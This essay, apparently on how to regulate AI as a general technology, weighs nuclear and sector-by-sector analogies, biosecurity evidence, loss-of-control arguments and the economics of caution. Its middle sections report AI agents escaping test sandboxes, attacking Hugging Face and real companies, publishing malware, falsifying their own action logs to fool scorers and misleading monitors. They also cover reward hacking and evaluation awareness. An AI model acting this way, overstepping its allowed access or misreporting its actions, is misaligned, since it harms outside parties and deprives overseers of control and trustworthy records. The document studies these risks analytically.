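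How much a test shows about an AI system's reliability depends on what the system is used for. Suppose a hospital wants a system that misses fewer than one urgent scan in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 3,000 urgent scans would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score is good evidence that the system meets the target, as long as the test scans resemble those it will be used on. But if doctors also ask the system about drug doses, the test provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of its answers. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people will ask a general model to do.

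Khlaaf concludes that without a defined operating domain, the number of possible uses makes assessing a general model "intractable". She lists 17 domains, from law to defence, and would have assessors examine each intended use separately, including who uses the system, how it connects to other equipment and whom it could harm.

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), Khlaaf accused AI companies of comparing AI's dangers to nuclear ones while resisting nuclear standards. Nuclear regulators check every component of a plant, down to the concrete, because small faults can combine into a disaster. She argued that companies unable to prevent today's harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, could hardly expect to control larger ones. She saw no scientific basis for predicting that AI would cause extinction. She also opposed a general licence for AI because AI consists of ordinary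 software and hardware. She feared such a licence would restrict much of computing and reserve its basic tools for a privileged few.

That fear is reasonable if the licence covers anything called AI. It is a weaker objection to a rule limited to the most expensive training runs, because such a rule would exempt almost all software.

Developers already write safety arguments about models in general. Anthropic argues in its risk report, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that arguments like these leave terms such as "catastrophe" undefined, and that companies decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. They prefer the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found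 risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it.

Nuclear regulators combine mathematical models of how a plant might fail with numerical limits on risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that this approach could be useful for AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". Regulators can't compare a rating of "low" with a numerical legal limit unless someone first expresses the risk as a number.

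Risk limits for nuclear power can't be applied directly to AI, however. Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. For a danger that would kill everyone at once, the same limit would allow a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 1% over a century.

Khlaaf is right that nobody can certify a model for every use. But a safety case can still be made for a defined environment, even if the model's tasks are open-ended. While a model runs only on its developer's computers, engineers can list its network connections, its permissions and the people who can stop it. They can then argue that it could not do serious damage from there, whatever its task. This is much harder to argue once millions of people use the model on their own systems.

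### Does AI make biological weapons easier to build?

A general technology can also make regulation in other fields less effective. Governments restrict some research on dangerous pathogens, but the difficulty of the work has probably stopped more would-be attackers than the law has. If an AI model can replace some of the necessary training, more people will be able to do the work, and the existing rules will protect the public less well.

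*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to use only the internet, and gave the others AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, with the safety filters switched off.

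Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Both groups considered YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

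The models are also out of date. The participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Medical research has the same problem, with the median randomised trial testing a model released 21 months earlier, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). At the recent pace, METR's time horizon for software tasks would double about five times in that time.

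AI seems to help more with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The paper adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. Trained people may be a concern in practice. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons.

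Companies have tested newer models, though less rigorously than Hong and colleagues did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections, a decision it called precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. By September 2026 it had concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

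Anthropic later asked teams of experts to plan difficult projects with Mythos 5.2, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their reports without the model. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still had poor judgement about which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold but doubts that such tests will show when a model is about to cross it.

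This evidence makes the threat credible, although nobody has a good estimate of its size. Anthropic's precaution was also much less burdensome than a ban on the model, but a filter on a general model affects everyone who asks it about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping harmless work.

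### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could correct its filters because its customers reach the model through a service the company controls. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters (or weights) of an open-weight model, so its developer can't make such a correction. The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one or retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

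Copying a model is also quick. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An ordinary portable drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours.

Enriched uranium is much easier to control than an AI model. A country needs a large plant to produce it, and a simple bomb takes tens of kilograms. If somebody steals some, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains, whereas somebody who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place. A 2024 comparison of the two technologies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also notes how visible the movement of nuclear material is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that nuclear material is finite and concentrated in a few places, while people can copy models and know-how indefinitely.

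In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticises the popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She argues that an American president who orders a nuclear strike causes the harm directly, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model may cause harm only later, when other people use it for purposes the company didn't choose. She quotes two experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a general ability. She still finds the comparison useful in one respect, because in both cases a single person can make a decision that affects millions.

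Governments can still have some control over the largest models after they are copied, because these models need many expensive chips to run well, and chips are easier to count and track than files. But publishing a model's weights is unusually hard to reverse. A developer who waits can still publish later if the model proves harmless, but can't withdraw published weights if someone discovers a dangerous use. This is a strong reason to test the most capable models before publishing their weights, but a weak reason to restrict small models whose abilities are already widely available.

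### Decisive and accumulative risks

Misuse of a downloaded model could contribute to a sudden disaster, and widespread ordinary use might also do lasting damage. Vredenburgh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks comes from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Ord takes the conventional view that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, but Kasirzadeh argues that harms people usually classify as ethical or social problems could also add up to an existential catastrophe. For example, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption might weaken institutions that would otherwise limit the damage from one another's failures.

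Generality makes simultaneous failures more plausible because many institutions may depend on the same few models. Suppose five banks each use an AI system with a 1% chance of serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If all five banks use the same model and a flaw in it causes the failure, the chance could be as high as 1%. American maize farmers had a similar problem in 1970, when most of their hybrid seed shared a trait that made the crop vulnerable to disease.

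A bank regulator may notice that several banks depend on the same AI model, but is less likely to know that hospitals, courts and power companies depend on it too. Each regulator could approve a reasonable use while total dependence on the model grew dangerous.

Kasirzadeh's argument is more convincing for a severe crisis than for an existential one. Countries have recovered from wars, bank failures and the collapse of governments, so anyone who expects permanent ruin has to explain why recovery would fail this time. AI might prevent recovery if it helped a tyranny suppress all opposition, or if people lost the skills to run essential services without it. Both are possible, but the evidence for either is much weaker than the evidence that shared software can fail in many places at once.

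### Electricity and regulation by sector

The usual objection to special rules for a general technology is that governments managed without them for electricity. An article in The Spectator Australia imagines a Department of Electricity, founded in 1900, that had to write one code for everything with a battery, a motor or wiring, from houses and aeroplanes to toys and toasters. The task would have been hopelessly complex. Governments instead regulate each use of electricity tightly, for instance through building codes that prevent fires. AI Frontiers also favours governing AI sector by sector.

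This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. A medical regulator knows how much harm a wrong dose can do, and a transport regulator knows how to test brakes. They can also specify the use and environment, as Khlaaf's safety case requires. A single AI regulator would have to learn every field and would probably do worse than the specialists in most of them.

But electricity is easier to regulate by use because only a few of its properties matter for safety, such as voltage and current, so an electrician can design safe wiring without knowing what people will plug into it. A power company can also cut off a customer, but nobody can cut off a person running a downloaded model. Even so, electricity is also regulated at the source. Governments regulate power companies, and grid operators keep the frequency steady across the network because no household could do this alone.

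The table compares how well sector rules work for different dangers.

| Danger | Best point of control | Can sector rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose | The hospital, before doctors rely on the system | Yes |
| AI helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | The model, and suppliers of genetic material and equipment | Partly |
| Criminals attack computers with a downloaded model | The developer, before it publishes the weights | Only by strengthening each target |
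| Many institutions depend on the same flawed model | The developer, and regulators who share information | Only if they look beyond their own sector |
| An AI agent breaks out of its developer's computers during a test | The developer's laboratory | No |

Biological misuse is an intermediate case because an attacker still needs physical materials. A company that sells synthetic DNA can refuse a suspicious order whether or not the customer has used AI. This screening also protects against misuse of open-weight models, which no developer can monitor. It is less effective against an attacker who knows how to avoid suspicion, and a capable model might supply that knowledge.

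When an AI agent escapes during a test, no hospital or bank is involved, so the regulators of those sectors have no reason to be there. A government could fill this gap by treating the development of the most capable models as a separate sector, much as it has separate rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The regulator would deal with a small number of companies and concentrate on testing, security and the decision to release a model, without needing to write rules for everyday products.

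## Is loss of control a danger that no other technology poses?

An AI agent that breaks out of its developer's computers is a manageable problem as long as somebody can find it and switch it off. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It is the best candidate for a danger that AI does not share with reactors, pathogens or greenhouse gases. The argument that it could happen has four premises:

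1. Developers are building AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals that developers intend.
3. Many different goals would give a system a reason to resist correction.
4. A capable enough system could resist successfully.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that most experts who give this warning call the probability unclear rather than high.

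### Evidence for the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that developers are building systems that pursue goals. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) cited early efforts to let the language model GPT-4 browse the web and run chemistry experiments. Companies now sell agents that work on a task for hours. A system can pursue a goal in this sense without feelings or consciousness. A chess program pursues checkmate because it picks moves that lead there and changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected.

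Bengio and his co-authors give two reasons why training can produce the wrong goals. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, which is rarely all that they want. They also can't train it on every situation, so it may behave in unintended ways when it meets a new one. In a well-known example of the first problem, from about ten years ago, a program learning to play a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same few targets without ever finishing the race, behaviour that researchers call reward hacking.

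Reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic describes a version of its model Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in settings that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulated exercise that could be completed only by attacking an outside company, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The result is good evidence that flawed training can make a system dangerous, but also suggests that better training can prevent this.

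The claim that an AI system would have a reason to resist correction rests more on logic than on observation. An agent with the goal of raising a company's sales can't raise them after somebody switches it off, and it will raise them less if somebody gives it a different job. Money, passwords and computing power are also useful for most goals. But a system could have goals that favour accepting correction, such as following its developer's current instructions. The argument therefore applies to many goals, but it doesn't show that any particular system will resist.

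The claim that a system could succeed is almost entirely extrapolation. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a future system might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world and exploit weaknesses in the software that banks and armed forces use. It might not need to do any of this if companies and governments let it make important decisions because checking its work had become too slow. Nobody has yet seen an AI system defeat a determined effort to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report* published in February 2026 concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

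### How do other hazards fail?

Operators may overlook a cracked pipe in a reactor, and managers may conceal it from inspectors, but the pipe is equally weak whether or not anyone is looking. Testing the pipe under high pressure therefore gives good evidence of how it will behave under the same pressure in use.

Pathogens can evolve to evade safeguards, and some viruses lie dormant in cells where the immune system doesn't detect them. But evolution works by trial and error, so doctors can often see drug resistance spreading and switch to another drug. An AI system that plans can reject a bad move before making it, so the people overseeing it might never see a failed attempt.

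Warming can reinforce itself, as when melting sea ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight. But it has no aims, so it will not try to get around defenses such as sea walls.

People already plan around safeguards. Embezzlers falsify accounts, and several governments have hidden work on nuclear weapons from international inspectors. Regulators have long dealt with deception, but until now the deceivers have been people, who take years to train and cannot be copied.

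The closest precedent in another technology is probably the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Until 2015 the company sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary journeys.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI system might learn to mislead its testers by behaving differently under test, without anyone intending it. This danger is distinctive also because real use might be too dangerous a way to find out. Releasing a dangerous AI system to check it would be much riskier than driving a polluting car down a motorway.

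### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began during tests at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. The models' instructions were to use one specified weakness in each exercise, but many were probably impossible to complete that way. For 198 of the 898, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer.

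Agents stuck on these exercises found unauthorised ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the hosting company Hugging Face. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

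The agents had already worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would also check how they had got the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

None of this suggests that the agents planned to harm people or overthrow anyone. But many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so they weren't simply confused about what they were allowed to do. A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

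About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications of the agent's own record of its actions. When agents gave a reason for wanting to falsify records, it was to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs of attempts to avoid detection by people. However, human investigators use the same records, so a technique that fools the scorer could also mislead them.

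The attack also provides some evidence about resistance to correction. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It found that 66 had a broader interest in acquiring passwords or shared computing resources, which the argument predicts for systems with many different goals. The agents showed less interest in preserving themselves. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. This isn't very reassuring, since such a group can continue after people have stopped some of its members.

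OpenAI stopped the agents, but not quickly. One of its teams had seen early signs of the problem in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand the significance of those signs. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the tests. It found no effect on its customers' data.

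METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so it relied heavily on AI to read them. It mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model lying but could not rule out that it had. People who investigate a reactor accident have no comparable reason to distrust their instruments.

### Other incidents in 2026

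Anthropic's September assessment covers four smaller incidents in exercises built by one outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading users' data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually did not stop.

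In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had given these statements too much weight. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

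Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It found no attempts at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the exercises. The table compares its findings with those on the Hugging Face attack.

| | Anthropic's four incidents | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent aim | Complete the assigned exercise | Mainly to fool a scorer |
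| Concealment | None found | Some falsified records, aimed at the scorer |
| Cooperation | None | About 1,200 agents in contact |
| Harm | Stolen and deleted data, malicious software on 15 systems | Stolen passwords and some private data |
| Discovery | Later search of old records | Security alert eight days after the break-in |

Companies have reported many other cases. OpenAI's first reports under its new disclosure policy covered six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), including some in which models hid mistakes (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. According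 to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

These incidents were far from existential catastrophes, and the companies could still stop the systems involved. The slow discoveries are more worrying, because a company can't correct an error it hasn't noticed.

### Could ordinary engineering faults explain the incidents?

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks OpenAI was simply careless. ExploitGym tests whether a system can break into computers, so he sees nothing rogue or surprising about a system that does so. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Scientific American that the hacking used no wholly new method. An expert quoted by Live Science said that AI companies benefit from making their models look extraordinarily capable, so people should separate the technical evidence from the marketing.

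The companies' findings support part of this explanation. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, it found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut by more than a hundredfold a model's tendency to attack infrastructure. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet.

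Newer models also behave better. Anthropic built a simulation resembling the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. This improvement fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of" (quoted in irvingwb, 2025).

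But carelessness doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to specified weaknesses in specified software, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a configuration error can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software work, Mythos 5 tried to leave its assigned environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

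The argument about loss of control requires only that a system pursue something its developers did not intend, not that it be malicious. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far outside OpenAI's intentions, though not if it implied malicious goals. The computer scientist Justin Cappos explained in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will use any available means to reach a goal unless developers train them not to. This mundane explanation is close to the argument's second premise.

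Critics have a stronger objection to inferring a permanent loss of control from these incidents. In July, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the more serious worry was a model that pretended to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and that he saw no sign of this in the attack. METR later found falsified records, which makes the case look somewhat worse, but the agents still made little effort to deceive people. The incidents therefore support the premise about unintended behaviour much better than the premise that a system could defeat a serious attempt to stop it.

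Future systems may also differ from today's, as critics of alarming forecasts often point out. Better training might make them more obedient, but a more capable system with the same faults might hide them better. The falling rates in Anthropic's simulations favour the first possibility only if models behave the same way outside simulations.

### What does passing a test prove?

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model misbehaves in one test out of 100. If the model passes 1,000 independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about one in 200,000. Now suppose that half of all dangerous models would recognise every test and behave well. After the model passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 5%. A million more tests would barely change that, so testers would need a different kind of evidence to lower it further.

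The numbers are invented, but models do sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. Bengio and colleagues had warned two years earlier that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation. They also pointed out that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training.

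Anthropic's incidents show another way that a test can mislead. People usually worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly in the real world. Mythos 5 behaved badly in the real world while writing that it was in a simulation. In Anthropic's later simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was fake. A careful model might do the same, since attacking an imaginary company hurts nobody, so the simulations can't settle whether these models would be reckless in a real attack.

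Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe when it tested its models before release. It had never tried an exercise that mixed real and simulated features and could not be solved by permitted means. It has since added one but expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can help, but it also has limits. During the incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model is not trying to hide anything.

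The experience of ordinary users is another source of evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that the danger of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Such evidence is sensible for a model too weak to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it would be much riskier to collect, and much weaker, for a model able to wait for a better opportunity to do harm.

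### When would mistakes become impossible to correct?

Probably no single ability makes an AI system impossible to control, because the outcome also depends on the people and defences around it. A company that detects an escaped system within eight days can still stop it if the system needs a month to establish copies that nobody can find, but not if it needs only two days. People could therefore lose control because AI improves or because their defences get worse.

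To remain out of reach after an escape, a system would have to obtain computers that its developer doesn't control, keep them powered and paid for, and stay hidden while companies and governments searched for it. The largest models need many specialised chips, which makes them easier to find. A system would be less conspicuous if it ran secretly on its own developer's computers and interfered with the monitoring there. Platformer quotes a Reuters report that monitoring systems became disconnected in some of OpenAI's earlier tests, though Reuters could not establish a link with the Hugging Face attack.

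People could also lose control of an AI system that never escaped. If hospitals, power companies and armies came to depend on one system, people might know how to switch it off but be unable to do so without killing many patients or leaving a country defenceless. A regulator could look for a warning sign of this, a lack of working alternatives, without knowing anything about the system's goals.

To detect dangerous abilities early, researchers can tell a model in a sealed test environment to evade a monitor or keep a copy of itself running. If the model really tries and fails, its goals matter less for now, because it couldn't do these things whatever its goals were. It might fail on purpose, so researchers would also need to train it to do as well as possible on these tasks. Even then, Bengio and colleagues' warning applies, and a regulator should leave a wide margin between what a model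 can do in the test and what would be dangerous.

Developers can also measure how quickly they would respond. They could plant harmless signs of an intrusion without telling the security team, then time how long the team takes to find them and stop the affected systems. Such drills would be useful even if loss of control proved very unlikely, since human hackers exploit the same delays.

Future incidents might reveal a change in behaviour before AI's abilities become overwhelming. It would be much more alarming if agents tried to deceive people rather than scorers, kept pursuing a goal after their task had ended, or continued after an unmistakable order to stop. But if a system could hide these signs, their absence would not show that it was safe. The most useful warnings would come from models capable enough to attempt concealment but still bad at it. There may be several such models if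 AI improves gradually, but none if it improves in large jumps.

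## What would be given up by caution about AI?

Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin is a sensible rule only when people lack reliable probabilities and care little about what they would give up by following it. Nobody can put a reliable probability on losing control of AI, but people may care a great deal about what they would give up, because the possible benefits include cures for major diseases, faster science and much higher incomes.

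### Benefits so far

In medicine, most of the benefits are still to come. *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* (Pacheco, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Insilico Medicine had started a Phase III trial, usually the last before approval, of rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease that has no cure. Insilico developed the drug with generative AI. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres at the highest dose, according to the website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*. The new trial will follow 320 patients for a year.

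As of November 2026, American and European regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI. Only 25% to 30% of drugs that enter Phase III go on to the next stage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But American regulators have authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, mostly to read scans.

Scientific benefits, such as Claude Fable 5.2's solutions to two black-hole problems, have come faster than large gains in income, which are still mostly a forecast. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers a case in which AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year. Consumption per person would then double in about seven years instead of about 35.

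### How much is safety worth?

Governments can also be cautious without giving up these benefits, by paying for work that makes AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

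Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mainly by limiting their own activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so similar spending might be worthwhile. But people knew that staying apart would slow the virus, whereas nobody has an equally reliable way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

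Jones's model includes how well spending reduces the risk from AI. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With no weight given to future generations, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

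Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

These results look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include the cost of only one of the ten years of spending.

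A simpler calculation gives a more modest answer. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Under Jones's main assumptions, it would lower a 1% risk by only about 0.03 points. If the risk were 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same spending would lower it by about 0.17 points and be worth roughly twice its cost. The spending would also be worth its cost at a 1% risk if it worked three times as well as Jones assumes.

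In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year. Spending on that scale is justified only if the risk is well above 1% or there is good evidence that the money would reduce it. A much smaller programme is easier to justify, because researchers can start with the most promising projects.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, which Jones measures as Weitzman does.

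At Weitzman's plausible value of 2, Jones's figures imply that a person who consumes *C* has a well-being of 7 − 1/*C*, where *C* is 1 for today's average American and death has a well-being of zero. The average American therefore has a well-being of 6, and unlimited wealth could raise it only to 7. If well-being would otherwise stay at 6 forever, risking extinction for unlimited wealth would be reasonable as long as the chance of extinction was below one in seven. But incomes would also grow without AI, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

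The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction in several cases.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Higher incomes justify only a small risk of extinction, unless the value of extra income falls slowly as people get richer, but longer lives can justify a much larger one. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and a second century of life is worth far more to most people than a larger house in the first.

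Nothing so far shows that AI will halve the death rate, and a cure for one lung disease would barely change it. Jones also left out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so the table shows when having AI would be better than never having it, but not that people should accept the risk now.

People would also reasonably disagree about the gamble. Someone who consumes half the American average has a well-being of 5 on the same scale. If incomes stayed fixed without AI, that person could accept twice as much risk as an average American in return for unlimited wealth.

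### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to existential risk, but he now argues that long delays in building superintelligence would usually be a mistake for people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live, and superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. They would then live about another 1,400 years on average. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, so building superintelligence would raise life expectancy unless the chance of extinction was above about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would fall to 33%.

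Waiting makes sense if the danger is falling quickly enough. In Bostrom's model, people go on dying at the usual rate, about 2.5% a year, while researchers make AI safer. The table gives the best delay before launching superintelligence. The figures in brackets assume that people discount future years of life by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
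|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29 years) |
| 10% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) |
| 50% | 7 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |

In the model without discounting, if the danger falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of extinction has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save about as many lives as would be lost to ordinary causes during that year.

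By Bostrom's measure, a treatment that killed 97% of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years would be slightly better than no treatment. Few people would accept those odds, partly because the calculation leaves out so much. Bostrom also sets aside future generations, whose existence is at stake, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people don't want to maximise their expected years of life in this way, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to launching at a 19% risk, although the people who die during a delay haven't agreed to wait either.

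### Giving up AI or delaying it

Bostrom's analogy is more persuasive against a permanent ban than against a short delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Even if superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths from the day it launched, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Jones's earlier model also gives some support to delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option of a pause, and corrected results from August 2025 show that pausing is best in some cases.

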